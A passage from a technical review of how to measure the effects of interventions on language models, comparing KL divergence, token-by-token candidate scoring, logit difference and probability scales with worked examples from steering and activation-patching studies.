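At full size the approximation is well off, because quadrupling the probability of "yes" isn't a small change. At a tenth it is within 5%. The log-odds fall in proportion to the dose while the divergence falls with its square, so in the last row "yes" has still gained 16% relative to "no" but the KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats. A divergence that looks negligible can go with a perfectly real shift between two answers. By the same rule, if one small dose produces a hundred times the divergence of another along the same direction, it is only about ten times as strong. The square root of the divergence is the fairer scale for comparing strengths. (Jensen-Shannon divergence also grows with the square of a small dose. Total variation grows in proportion to it.)

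Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added vectors in 64 random directions, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted KL divergence closely matched the observed one, both at the position of the intervention and up to 16 positions later. Random directions may be a fairly easy test, though, because most of what they change never reaches the output.

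Shafran and Geva found that, for a given prompt, the output is sensitive to movement along only a few directions. The effective number of these directions had a median of between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Two vectors of the same length can therefore produce very different divergences, and the same vector can produce different divergences on different prompts. Shafran and Geva also computed directions for concepts by subtracting average activations on neutral text from those on text about the concept. The output was 90% more sensitive to movement along these directions than along random ones.

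A divergence can be large even if the output did not move where the researcher wanted. Shafran and Geva gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and considered adding a direction for "green" at each position. The output was most sensitive at the last position, but much of the change there went to other tokens. The correlation between the logit changes and the target token was 0.14 at that position, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The predicted effect on the probability of "green" was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word as at the last position.

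### From one position to a whole text

If each run generates its own reply, the two texts soon differ, and from then on the next-token distributions differ partly because the runs are continuing different texts. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by feeding both runs the same tokens, so the researcher can compute the divergence at every position.

These per-position divergences add up to something meaningful if the text comes from the right place. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities of a whole text $y$ in the baseline and intervened runs, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the next-token distributions at position $t$, given the tokens of $y$ before it. Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, the log ratio of $P$ and $Q$ is a sum, and

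$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\Big].$$

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over texts sampled from the baseline at temperature 1 without truncation.

In the running example, the first token diverges by 0.034 nats. Suppose the reply has a second token, which diverges by 0.5 nats after "yes" and by 0.01 nats after anything else. The baseline writes "yes" 2% of the time, so the divergence over whole replies is 0.034 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.054 nats. A researcher who feeds in a reply that starts with "yes" gets 0.534 nats, about ten times as much. That figure is correct for replies that start with "yes", but the baseline rarely writes them.

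The summed divergence grows with the length of the text, so many researchers divide it by the number of positions. This makes texts of different lengths comparable but can hide a local effect. A divergence of 0.5 nats at one position in a 100-token text, with none elsewhere, gives an average of 0.005 nats. Reporting the value at each position as well is safer.

Researchers can also record just the log ratio $\log p_t(y_t)/q_t(y_t)$ for the token that actually comes next in the text, which requires only one probability per run at each position instead of the whole distribution. *Right Reset* (Vegeto, 2026) introduces a method for cutting long documents into pieces. The method deletes everything before a possible cut, an intervention on the input, and measures how much the model's activations on the following text change. The paper also measures the effect of this deletion with the log ratio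 and the KL divergence. Vegeto points out that the average log ratio equals the KL divergence if the tokens are sampled from the unaltered model, but that the words of an existing document are not sampled from it.

Even with the right samples, the log ratio is noisy. In the running example it has a mean of 0.034 nats and a standard deviation of 0.20, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes about 3,500 sampled tokens. Computing the sum over the whole vocabulary gives the mean from one pair of forward passes.

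A biased estimate can still rank places in a text roughly correctly. In one test, Vegeto chose cuts in literary and technical texts where the log ratio on the document's own words was small, then checked them with the full KL divergence. In all six models, the average divergence was lower at the chosen cuts than at the places left uncut, by 0.27 to 1.48.

### Why average loss can stay put

A model's average loss on a text is the average of $-\log$ probability over the tokens of that text. Comparing it with and without an intervention looks like a natural test of whether the intervention changed anything, but the change in loss is the same log ratio, averaged over the words of the corpus. If $r$ is the distribution that the corpus words follow at some position, then

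$$\text{change in loss} = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\log\frac{p}{q}\Big] = D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, q) - D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p).$$

The loss rises if the intervened model is further from the corpus than the baseline is, but two models can be equally far from the corpus and still be far from each other.

In the running example, every "no" in the corpus raises the loss by 0.069 nats and every "yes" lowers it by 1.386 nats. If the correct first word is "no" in 87.6% of cases and "yes" in 4.4%, the two effects cancel and the average loss doesn't change. If "yes" is correct more often than that, the loss falls and the intervention looks like an improvement. The KL divergence is 0.034 nats however often each word is correct. A stable average loss is decent evidence that an intervention has not made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but the model's predictions may still have changed.

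### Zeroed reasoning steps

Li and colleagues used the averaged, teacher-forced form of KL divergence to study models that reason in six hidden steps. They compared two training methods, Coconut and CODI, on three base models ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B. Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input, while CODI trains the hidden steps to match the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning.

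The flip rate counts answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It depended on which step was set to zero, and in several models zeroing the middle steps had the largest effect. Coconut models generally changed their answers more often than CODI models, and stronger base models changed theirs less often than weaker ones.

The last result may mean that a single step matters less in a stronger model, or just that the stronger model's answers start with larger leads. A divergence could help tell these explanations apart, but Li and colleagues used theirs to study where a disturbance goes. For each pair of an altered step and a later one, they averaged $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ over the tokens of the correct answer and then over the questions. With six steps, this gives fifteen numbers.

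They then divided each number by the total, because the raw sizes varied between base models. In models that write out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence on the grade-school maths problems went from one step to the next. In the hidden-step models, this share was markedly lower, and more of the influence went to the late steps. The study never compares the flip rate and the divergence on the same question, so it doesn't establish how often the divergence detects an effect that the flip rate misses.

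The fixed text also limits what the divergences mean. Li and colleagues fed in the correct answer inside a set phrase, such as "The answer is", which avoids sampling noise. But when a model would have given a different answer, the divergence is measured on text it would seldom generate. A vector of zeros may also be unlike anything the later steps normally receive, so Li and colleagues repeated the flip-rate test with five other replacements, including average vectors and random noise. The pattern across steps stayed much the same.

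The output distribution can look settled on one answer while the hidden states still hold information about the alternative, which limits any measure based on that distribution. Li and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions for which repeated sampling had given both answers. They scored "Yes" and "No" by teacher forcing at each hidden step and found that one answer dominated from early on. But when they used a probe, a separate readout applied to the hidden step, both answers kept noticeable support until the last step.

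### Splitting the divergence by tokens

A single number for the whole vocabulary hides which tokens moved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, use an exact way to split it. Let $A$ be a set of answer tokens, say "yes" and "no", and $R$ the rest of the vocabulary. Let $p_A$ and $q_A$ be the total probability of the answers in each run. Then

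$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = K_M + p_A K_A + (1-p_A)K_R.$$

$K_M$ is the divergence between the two-way splits $(p_A, 1-p_A)$ and $(q_A, 1-q_A)$, so it measures whether the model has become more or less likely to give one of the answers at all. $K_A$ is the divergence between the two runs' distributions over the answers, after rescaling the answer probabilities in each run to sum to one. $K_R$ is the same quantity for the rest of the vocabulary.

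In the running example, the answers have a total probability of 0.92 in both runs and the other tokens' probabilities do not change, so $K_M$ and $K_R$ are zero. The whole divergence comes from the choice between the answers, which contributes 0.92 × 0.0374 = 0.034 nats. A hypothetical second intervention lowers the answers' total from 0.92 to 0.80 but keeps "no" 45 times as probable as "yes", with the extra probability spread proportionally over the other tokens. Its divergence is 0.055 nats, all of it in $K_M$. The second intervention therefore has the larger KL divergence, even though it does not affect the choice between "yes" and "no".

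Zhang and colleagues used the split to find out why some interventions gave conflicting results on prompts where the model chooses between "himself" and "herself". They had scaled the interventions to match a reference on $K_R$ alone, which brought the remaining vocabulary closer to the reference but moved the divergence within the two answers further from it.

The same identity applies when a researcher saves space by keeping only the most probable tokens separate and merging all the others into one bucket, using the same bucket for both runs. The merged divergence omits the term $(1-p_A)K_R$, where $A$ is now the set of tokens kept separate. This term can't be negative, so the merged divergence is a lower bound on the true value.

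This holds only if the leftover probability stays in the calculation. In the running example, keeping "no" and merging all other tokens gives 0.90 log(0.90/0.84) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.16) = 0.015 nats, below the true value of 0.034. Dropping the other tokens leaves only the first term, 0.062 nats, which is nearly twice the true value. Keeping "yes" and "no" and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.037 nats, which is also too high.

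A judge or parser also merges replies when it reduces them to labels. If a fixed rule sorts complete replies into "yes", "no" and "unclear", the divergence between the label distributions can't exceed the divergence between the distributions over replies.

### Hints about the user

Yan and colleagues show how a divergence at a single position can be used instead of generating many replies. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write fifty sets of matched conversations. In the cued version, the user's messages hinted at a race, gender or age group, through details such as cultural references or hobbies, without naming the group. The neutral version had no such hints. Every conversation ended with a request for five films, and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered it.

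To find the layers that carry the hint, Yan and colleagues patched activations from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, at the last position before the reply. Generating a full list of films for every layer and conversation would have been expensive, so they compared distributions over the first token of the reply and scored each layer by

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{JS}}(\text{patched}, \text{cued})}{D_{\text{JS}}(\text{neutral}, \text{cued})}.$$

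If the cued and neutral distributions are 0.30 nats apart, and patching a layer leaves only 0.06 nats to the cued distribution, that layer scores 0.8. (In practice they added 0.005 to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost nothing, and cut scores off at 0 and 1.)

The samples they inspected all had a high divergence between the cued and neutral runs. The top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of it, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. These tokens were the first fragments of titles associated with the group, not common function words. This comparison changed the prompt and did not intervene on the activations, so a steering vector's effect may not be equally concentrated.

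A token's share of the total is meaningful for Jensen-Shannon divergence because each token's contribution is zero or more. In the running example, "yes" contributes 95% and "no" 5%. The terms of KL divergence can have opposite signs, so "no" alone would account for 181% of the total.

The choice of formula made little difference to the ranking of layers. When Yan and colleagues switched to total variation or to a KL divergence that treats both directions equally, seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same. The choice of token position may matter more. The first token belongs to the first film title, so a hint that affects only later titles can leave the distribution at that token unchanged. Yan and colleagues also left out the 40% of conversations with the smallest divergence when ranking layers, which makes sense for patching but excludes any such cases.

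In the ten layers that Yan and colleagues ranked highest, the size of the activation difference between the cued and neutral runs correlated with how far the finished list of films shifted, at up to 0.87 for one group in one model. The correlation was weak for hints that the user was white, which produced no significant shift in any model. The researchers then suppressed the direction associated with race at the highest-ranked layers while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen3-8B, at the highest strength they tried, this lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while a random direction of matched size changed it by 0.1 points. The drop was at most 3 points in Llama-3-8B, and there was no effect in Mistral-7B.

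## How are chosen answers scored, and on which scale should the change be read?

Candidate scoring measures only the answers the researcher cares about, so it can detect a change in a rare answer that a full-vocabulary divergence would miss. But the researcher has to choose those answers in advance, decide how to combine their tokens' scores, and pick a scale for the result. Each of these choices can change the size of the measured effect, and some can change its direction.

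### Scoring an answer token by token

Suppose a user asks a model about a job offer, and a researcher wants to know whether an intervention makes the model favour "Take the offer" over "Decline". The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the prompt and the answer prefix, meaning any words that lead into the answer, such as "My advice:". Both runs get the same text.
2. Append one candidate and run the model on the whole text.
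3. For each token of the candidate, read the log-probability the model gives it after the text before it.
4. Add up these log-probabilities to get the candidate's score.
5. Score the other candidate in the same way and subtract. The result is the margin.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the intervention, and subtract the baseline margin from the intervened one.

For a prompt $x$ and a candidate $a$ with tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, the score, the margin and the effect are

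$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}), \qquad M = S(a) - S(b), \qquad \Delta M = M_{\text{intervened}} - M_{\text{baseline}}.$$

| Candidate | Baseline tokens | Baseline score | Intervened tokens | Intervened score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decline" | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "Take the offer" | −0.9, −0.4, −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.7, −0.4, −0.2 | −1.3 |

The margin of "Decline" over "Take the offer" falls from 0.3 to −0.2 nats, an effect of −0.5 nats. The probability of "Decline" relative to "Take the offer" therefore shrinks by a factor of 1.65. Greedy decoding produces "Take the offer" in both runs because "Take" is the more likely first token even in the baseline (0.41 against 0.30), although "Decline" is the more likely whole answer in the baseline (0.30 against 0.22).

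The softmax in step 3 runs over the full vocabulary. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers this way, with no temperature and no top-k or top-p truncation, so the decoding settings that distort sampled text do not affect the scores.

A tokenizer may join the last characters of the prompt to the first characters of the candidate, which shifts the boundary between them. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) guards against this by finding the longest run of tokens the prompt shares with the combined text, scoring only what follows, and checking that the tokens decode back to the original string. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the intervention on while the model processes the candidate. If it stays on, it is applied more times to a three-token answer than to a one-token answer.

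Scoring only the first token takes less compute but often fails to distinguish between answers. In Huang and Liu's experiment, for example, the numbers 17 and 15 both began with the digit 1. For the same reason, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read values off bar charts, scores complete numbers.

The score of "1" also includes the probability of every reply that continues to "12", so scoring must account for where an answer ends. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had open models estimate a questionnaire total between 0 and 24 from interview transcripts. The intended rule multiplied each number's probability by the probability that the next token was not a digit. The code did this only for numbers that begin a longer candidate, such as "1", but when Lin rescored 25 participants with the full rule,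 no total changed by more than 0.008 points. For answers in words, a researcher can add the end-of-reply token to each candidate.

### Sum or mean

Every extra token lowers the sum, so longer answers tend to score worse. Many researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. In the baseline run above, this gives "Decline" −1.2 and "Take the offer" −0.5, which reverses the ranking.

The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. As *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* points out, a softmax over the sums gives the model's distribution over the candidates, given that it writes one of them. A softmax over the means also gives numbers that add up to one, but they don't have this interpretation. "Decline" gets 0.57 from the sums and 0.33 from the means.

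Averaging log-probability over tokens can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether models prefer the grammatically correct form of a verb, in cases where the singular took two tokens and the plural took one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher mean log-probability. This is probably because the second half of a split word is nearly certain once the model has seen the first half. If the two halves have log-probabilities of −4 and −0.1, their mean is −2.05, which is higher than the −3 of a one-token word, even though the split word is less probable overall, with a total of −4.1.

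*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two other corrections. The first divides the answer's log-probability by its number of characters, which removes the dependence on how the tokenizer splits words. The second, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, to correct for answers that are likely whatever the question is. None of these corrections is reliably better for judging accuracy. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, found that dividing by length in bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' scores when the answers differed slightly in length.

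Those studies rank answers within one run, whereas an intervention study compares the same answers across two runs. An answer's length doesn't change between runs, so a subtracted length penalty cancels in $\Delta M$. The term subtracted in pointwise mutual information also cancels if it comes from the baseline in both runs. Dividing by length does not cancel, because it shrinks the change in a three-token answer to a third and leaves the change in a one-token answer as it was. Suppose an intervention raises the log-probability of "Decline" (one token) by 0.2 nats and that of "Take the offer" (three tokens) by 0.3. The summed log-probabilities then shift by 0.1 nats towards "Take the offer", but the per-token means shift by 0.1 towards "Decline".

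The sum is therefore the safer choice for measuring interventions. When all candidates have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor, so they agree on the direction of the change. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) scores steering by mean log-probability and compares raw margins only within one answer format, because margins for letters, words and code names are on different scales.

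### Spellings and leftover probability

Most answers can be written in several ways. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" after a space are usually different tokens, and the model divides the answer's probability among them. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate patients' risk as HIGH or LOW. For each answer, it added up the probabilities of a fixed set of tokens that differed in capitalization and spacing.

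The same sum can be computed from logits. *TAD* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about audio, pools the logits $z_i$ of a family $A$ of spellings as

$$z_A = \log \sum_{i \in A} e^{z_i}.$$

The difference between two pooled logits is the log-odds of one family against the other. Averaging the logits instead would let a rare spelling lower the score of a common answer.

In an example from Lin, an answer has two spellings with probability 0.25 each, and its rival has a single spelling with probability 0.40. When the probabilities of the two spellings are added, the first answer leads by 0.22 nats. Either spelling alone trails the rival by 0.47 nats, and greedy decoding would produce the rival. If a researcher scored only the spelling "no", an intervention that just made the model switch from "no" to "No" would look like a drop in the probability of that answer.

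Synonyms are harder because nobody can list them all. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" may express the same answer, but each takes probability from the other. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found a simple remedy: showing the model the answer choices in the prompt, together with at least one worked example. This moves probability onto the listed choices but doesn't always improve accuracy.

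The total probability of all candidates (the candidate mass) shows how much of the model's output the scoring covers. In the clinical study it never fell below 0.98. Dividing each candidate's probability by the mass makes the scores sum to one, but the scores then no longer show whether the mass was 0.98 or 0.02.

The total probability mass on the answers can change substantially while their normalized probabilities stay the same. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the intervention lowered the total for "yes" and "no" from 0.92 to 0.80 but kept their ratio at 45, so neither the margin nor the normalized probabilities would change. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports similar drops after further training, which changes the weights but poses the same measurement problem. The base model put 0.91 to 0.95 of its next-token probability on the answer letters A and B. After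 reinforcement learning from human feedback, that share fell below 0.40 in most setups. In those setups, a preference for A over B describes a choice the model would rarely make unprompted.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, both scored candidate answers and generated free replies. They showed each vision-language model an image along with the model's earlier reasoning about a different image, which supported a different answer. The margin was the mean log-probability of the answer that fitted the current image minus that of the old answer. Deleting the sentences with evidence from the old reasoning (an intervention on the input) raised the margin by an average of 2.07 across 16 models, while deleting other text of equal length raised it by 0.06. In the free replies, the share giving the old answer fell by 64 percentage points, but the share giving the correct answer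 rose by only 45, and the share matching neither rose from 8% to 27%. The margin doesn't measure this last change because it compares only the two candidate answers.

### An early case for scoring steering by likelihood

Studies of steering vectors once relied mostly on sample texts and multiple-choice questions. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that an evaluation should also account for the probabilities the model assigns to the text. They asked for test prompts close to the intended use, results that are comparable across behaviours, and a baseline run.

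Their example uses Llama 2 7B Chat and a steering vector for myopia, the preference for quick rewards. The system prompt told the model to be farsighted. The question offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and the reply began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". With the vector added, the model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. The most probable next tokens were these:

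| Baseline run | Probability | Steered run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| option | 0.387 | latter | 0.39 |
| latter | 0.307 | immediate | 0.39 |
| wait | 0.139 | shorter | 0.10 |
| better | 0.05 | short | 0.06 |
| later | 0.029 | option | 0.03 |

"Immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a total probability of 0.55 in the steered run. None of them was among the ten most likely tokens in the baseline run, so each had a probability of at most 0.004 there. The log-odds of "immediate" against "latter" rose by at least 4.3 nats, from −4.3 or lower to about zero.

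Pres and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which keeps only the four most probable tokens in the steered run. About 59% of random seeds would have given a short-term word, and the one they show happened to give "latter".

The table also shows why the choice of candidates matters. The probability of "latter" rose from 0.307 to 0.39, so a researcher who scored only that word would conclude that the myopia vector had made the model more patient. That probability rose because "option" and "wait" lost most of their probability, and part of it went to "latter".

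Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each prompt, a positive one that shows the behaviour and a negative one that shows its opposite. Llama 2 7B Chat scored the likelihood of every continuation with and without the intervention. The researchers rescaled the likelihoods in each run by the average of the highest likelihood for a negative continuation and the lowest for a positive one, so the results are not in nats. They averaged the changes over the cases where the baseline showed the weakest preference for the behaviour, meaning the least likely positive continuations and the most likely negative ones.

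They tested two methods. Contrastive activation addition is the averaged steering vector that Braun used. Inference-time intervention shifts selected attention heads along a direction associated with truthful answers. For the weakest quarter of cases, the changes were:

| Intervention | Positive continuations | Negative continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
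| Contrastive addition, away from hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Contrastive addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Contrastive addition, myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Contrastive addition, sycophancy | +0.01 | −0.01 |

(Corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction or changes from humans. Pres and colleagues tested the sycophancy vector on truthful and false statements, to see whether it made the model less truthful.)

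Only the first method clearly moved both groups of answers the right way. The myopia vector lowered the likelihood of both, and the patient answers fell further than the short-sighted ones. Scored by the margin between them, this would count as a success of 0.03, but the separate columns show that short-sighted answers did not become more likely. Pres and colleagues concluded that contrastive addition works less well than earlier studies had reported.

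The test covers only one model. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's sentences may be unlike anything Llama would write, but they consider this a minor problem because they compare the same sentences in both runs. The comparison cancels any fixed penalty for unfamiliar text, but an intervention may also change how well the model handles such text, and the comparison would not cancel that change.

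### One shift on three scales

Once the researcher has scores from both runs, the change can be stated in probability, in log-probability or in log-odds. For two single tokens, the log-odds of one against the other equals their logit difference. The scales can give very different impressions. The table shows what happens when an intervention raises an answer's log-odds against everything else by exactly one nat:

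| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 13 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 23 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 0.9996 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

Probability changes most near 50% and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Log-probability works well for rare answers but barely changes when the answer is already likely. The change in log-odds is the same in every row. The rise from 0.2% to 0.3% that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured is 0.41 nats in log-odds.

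The case for log-odds is that each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final stream. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This shifts the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, but the effect on the probability depends on what they contribute.

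Theory and experiment suggest that steering vectors act additively on the log-odds scale, within limits. In a simplified model of steering, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that a vector of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ before renormalization, where $M(z)$ is a fixed number for that token. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change in proportion to $\alpha$.

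Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked whether the model would say certain statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied the strength $m$ of a steering vector and the number $N$ of earlier questions in the prompt that already had persona-like answers. Their formula for the log-odds of a persona-like answer is

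$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

with four fitted constants ($\alpha$ is here one of them, not the steering strength). Its predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas.

Under this formula, a steady change in log-odds looks like a sudden change in behaviour. If $N = 0$, $b = -6$ and $a = 2$, raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 1.6 percentage points to the probability, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 38 points. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the vector has no effect until its strength reaches some threshold.

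Bigelow and colleagues found that the linear relation no longer held at large steering strengths, and that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so individual questions may follow it less closely. Averages can also hide changes in the wrong direction, so Braun reports both the mean shift and the share of inputs whose logit difference fell under steering.

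A large shift in log-odds may change few answers. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered models that answered "Yes" for correct and "No" for incorrect. The logit difference moved by 2.39 nats per unit of strength, against 0.0001 for matched random directions. Going from strength −1 to +1 therefore multiplied the odds of "correct" by more than 100, but the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. The models also answered with letters, which adds effects tied to the letters themselves. Under one assignment of letters, the logit difference moved by 0.46 nats per unit, about a fifth as much, but the share of "correct" verdicts rose by 2.7 points, nearly a third as much. As with flip rates, the number of changed verdicts depends on how many were close to even odds before steering.

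### How the scale changed the findings of patching studies

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that the choice of scale can change which parts of a model seem to matter. In one test, they gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that push the model away from the right name. Zhang and Nanda swapped the names so that the model favoured the wrong one, patched in each head's activation from the run on the original sentence, and checked which heads had an unusual effect.

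Measured by probability, one of the two harmful heads, number 10 in layer 11 (counting from zero), went unnoticed. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of more than 0.027. The head's effect was −0.022. To pass the threshold, it would have had to remove nearly all the probability that was left. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both heads. (For a single prompt, a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is 2.2 percentage points but 1.34 nats of log-odds.)

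When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original correct name dropped to 0.0005. They then couldn't detect either of the two harmful heads using probability, but they could still detect both using logit difference.

The scale also affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts when completing prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". An influential earlier study had proposed that recall happens at the last token of the subject (the end of "Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers at every position and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another landmark, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position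 mattered more depended on the scale. A likely reason is that probability exaggerates the effects of patches that bring the answer close to a tie and shrinks the effects of the rest.

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference, considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative, and advised against probability. They argued that subtracting a rival answer's logit makes the measure more specific. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by the same amount. Patching it makes "Mary" more probable, even though the head doesn't help choose between Mary and John. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" stays the same, so the head shows no effect on logit difference.

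Patching studies usually also rescale the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does this for whole answers:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the margin is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, $R$ is 0.5. This ratio can be compared across prompts, but it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close to each other.

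Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued for measuring logit difference rather than counting changed predictions. In the same task with two names, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Patching along a single direction in one feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Reducing 3.5 by that much leaves about 1.9, so the right name is still more than six times as probable. Makelov and colleagues still consider the effect important, because models often spread a signal over several components, and three components of this strength together would change the prediction.

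The logit difference measured the effect of this patch correctly, but a large effect does not prove that the model normally uses the patched direction for the task. Makelov and colleagues chose this direction to demonstrate that illusion. They showed that patching it works by switching on a pathway that is normally dormant. Patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, raised the logit difference by 8%, slightly helping the model give the right name.

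### What has changed in the advice since

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most but recommend computing several measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. They worry mainly about false positives. Suppose the logit difference for "Paris" over "Rome" is 4.5 in the clean run and −4.5 in the corrupted run, where "Rome" has a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01. A patch that just breaks the computation might make all tokens about equally likely, which brings the logit difference to 0. The patch would then appear to have restored half of the model's knowledge, although the model can no longer name either city. The separate log-probabilities would reveal the error by showing that "Rome" had become much less likely while "Paris" had not become more likely.

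Most later patching studies have kept logit difference and reported other measures with it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model on 160 prompt pairs. It reported the log-probability of each of the two answers alongside the logit difference, a check that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

When a question has more than two options, a researcher has to decide what to subtract from the correct option's logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts the average logit change over all four options from the correct option's change, because a component can support the right answer by lowering the wrong logits. If it lowers each of the three wrong logits by 2 and leaves the correct one unchanged, the average falls by 1.5 and the score is 1.5. Raising only the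 correct logit by 2 also gives 1.5, so the score reflects both mechanisms but doesn't distinguish them.

The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared the logit of the right answer, the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer and the difference between them, and found that the choice did not significantly change where information seemed to flow. All three are logit measures, so their agreement doesn't show whether a probability measure would give the same result.

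*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) made a more demanding comparison. The study looked for the parts of a model through which a steering vector changes its refusals, and a vector like that may affect many tokens besides the two in a logit difference. So the paper also used a directional form of KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{corrupted}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}),$$

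which grows as the whole output distribution moves away from the corrupted run and towards the clean one. An ordinary KL divergence from the corrupted run would also be large if the patch moved the output somewhere else entirely. The directional measure and logit difference gave similar results, and the paper kept logit difference as its main measure. This is good support for the older advice in one setting, steering refusals, where two tokens may capture most of what matters.

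*Beyond Patching* (2026) partly returns to probability by reporting the difference between two answers' probabilities alongside their logit difference. It does so because other tokens can take much of the probability, and the total left for the two answers varies between prompts. If the answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 on one prompt and 0.0088 and 0.0012 on another, the logit difference is 2.0 both times. The probability difference is 0.76 on the first prompt but 0.0076 on the second, where the model almost always writes something else.

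Probabilities are also easy to add when many answers are correct. In one task in *Beyond Patching*, the model must complete a range of years with an end later than the start. If the range starts in 1741 and the model has already written "17", every two-digit ending above 41 is correct. The measure is the total probability of those endings minus the total for 41 and below. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals would put the same comparison on the log-odds scale, with endings pooled instead of spellings.

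## What did finer measures show about models that are asked whether a concept was injected?

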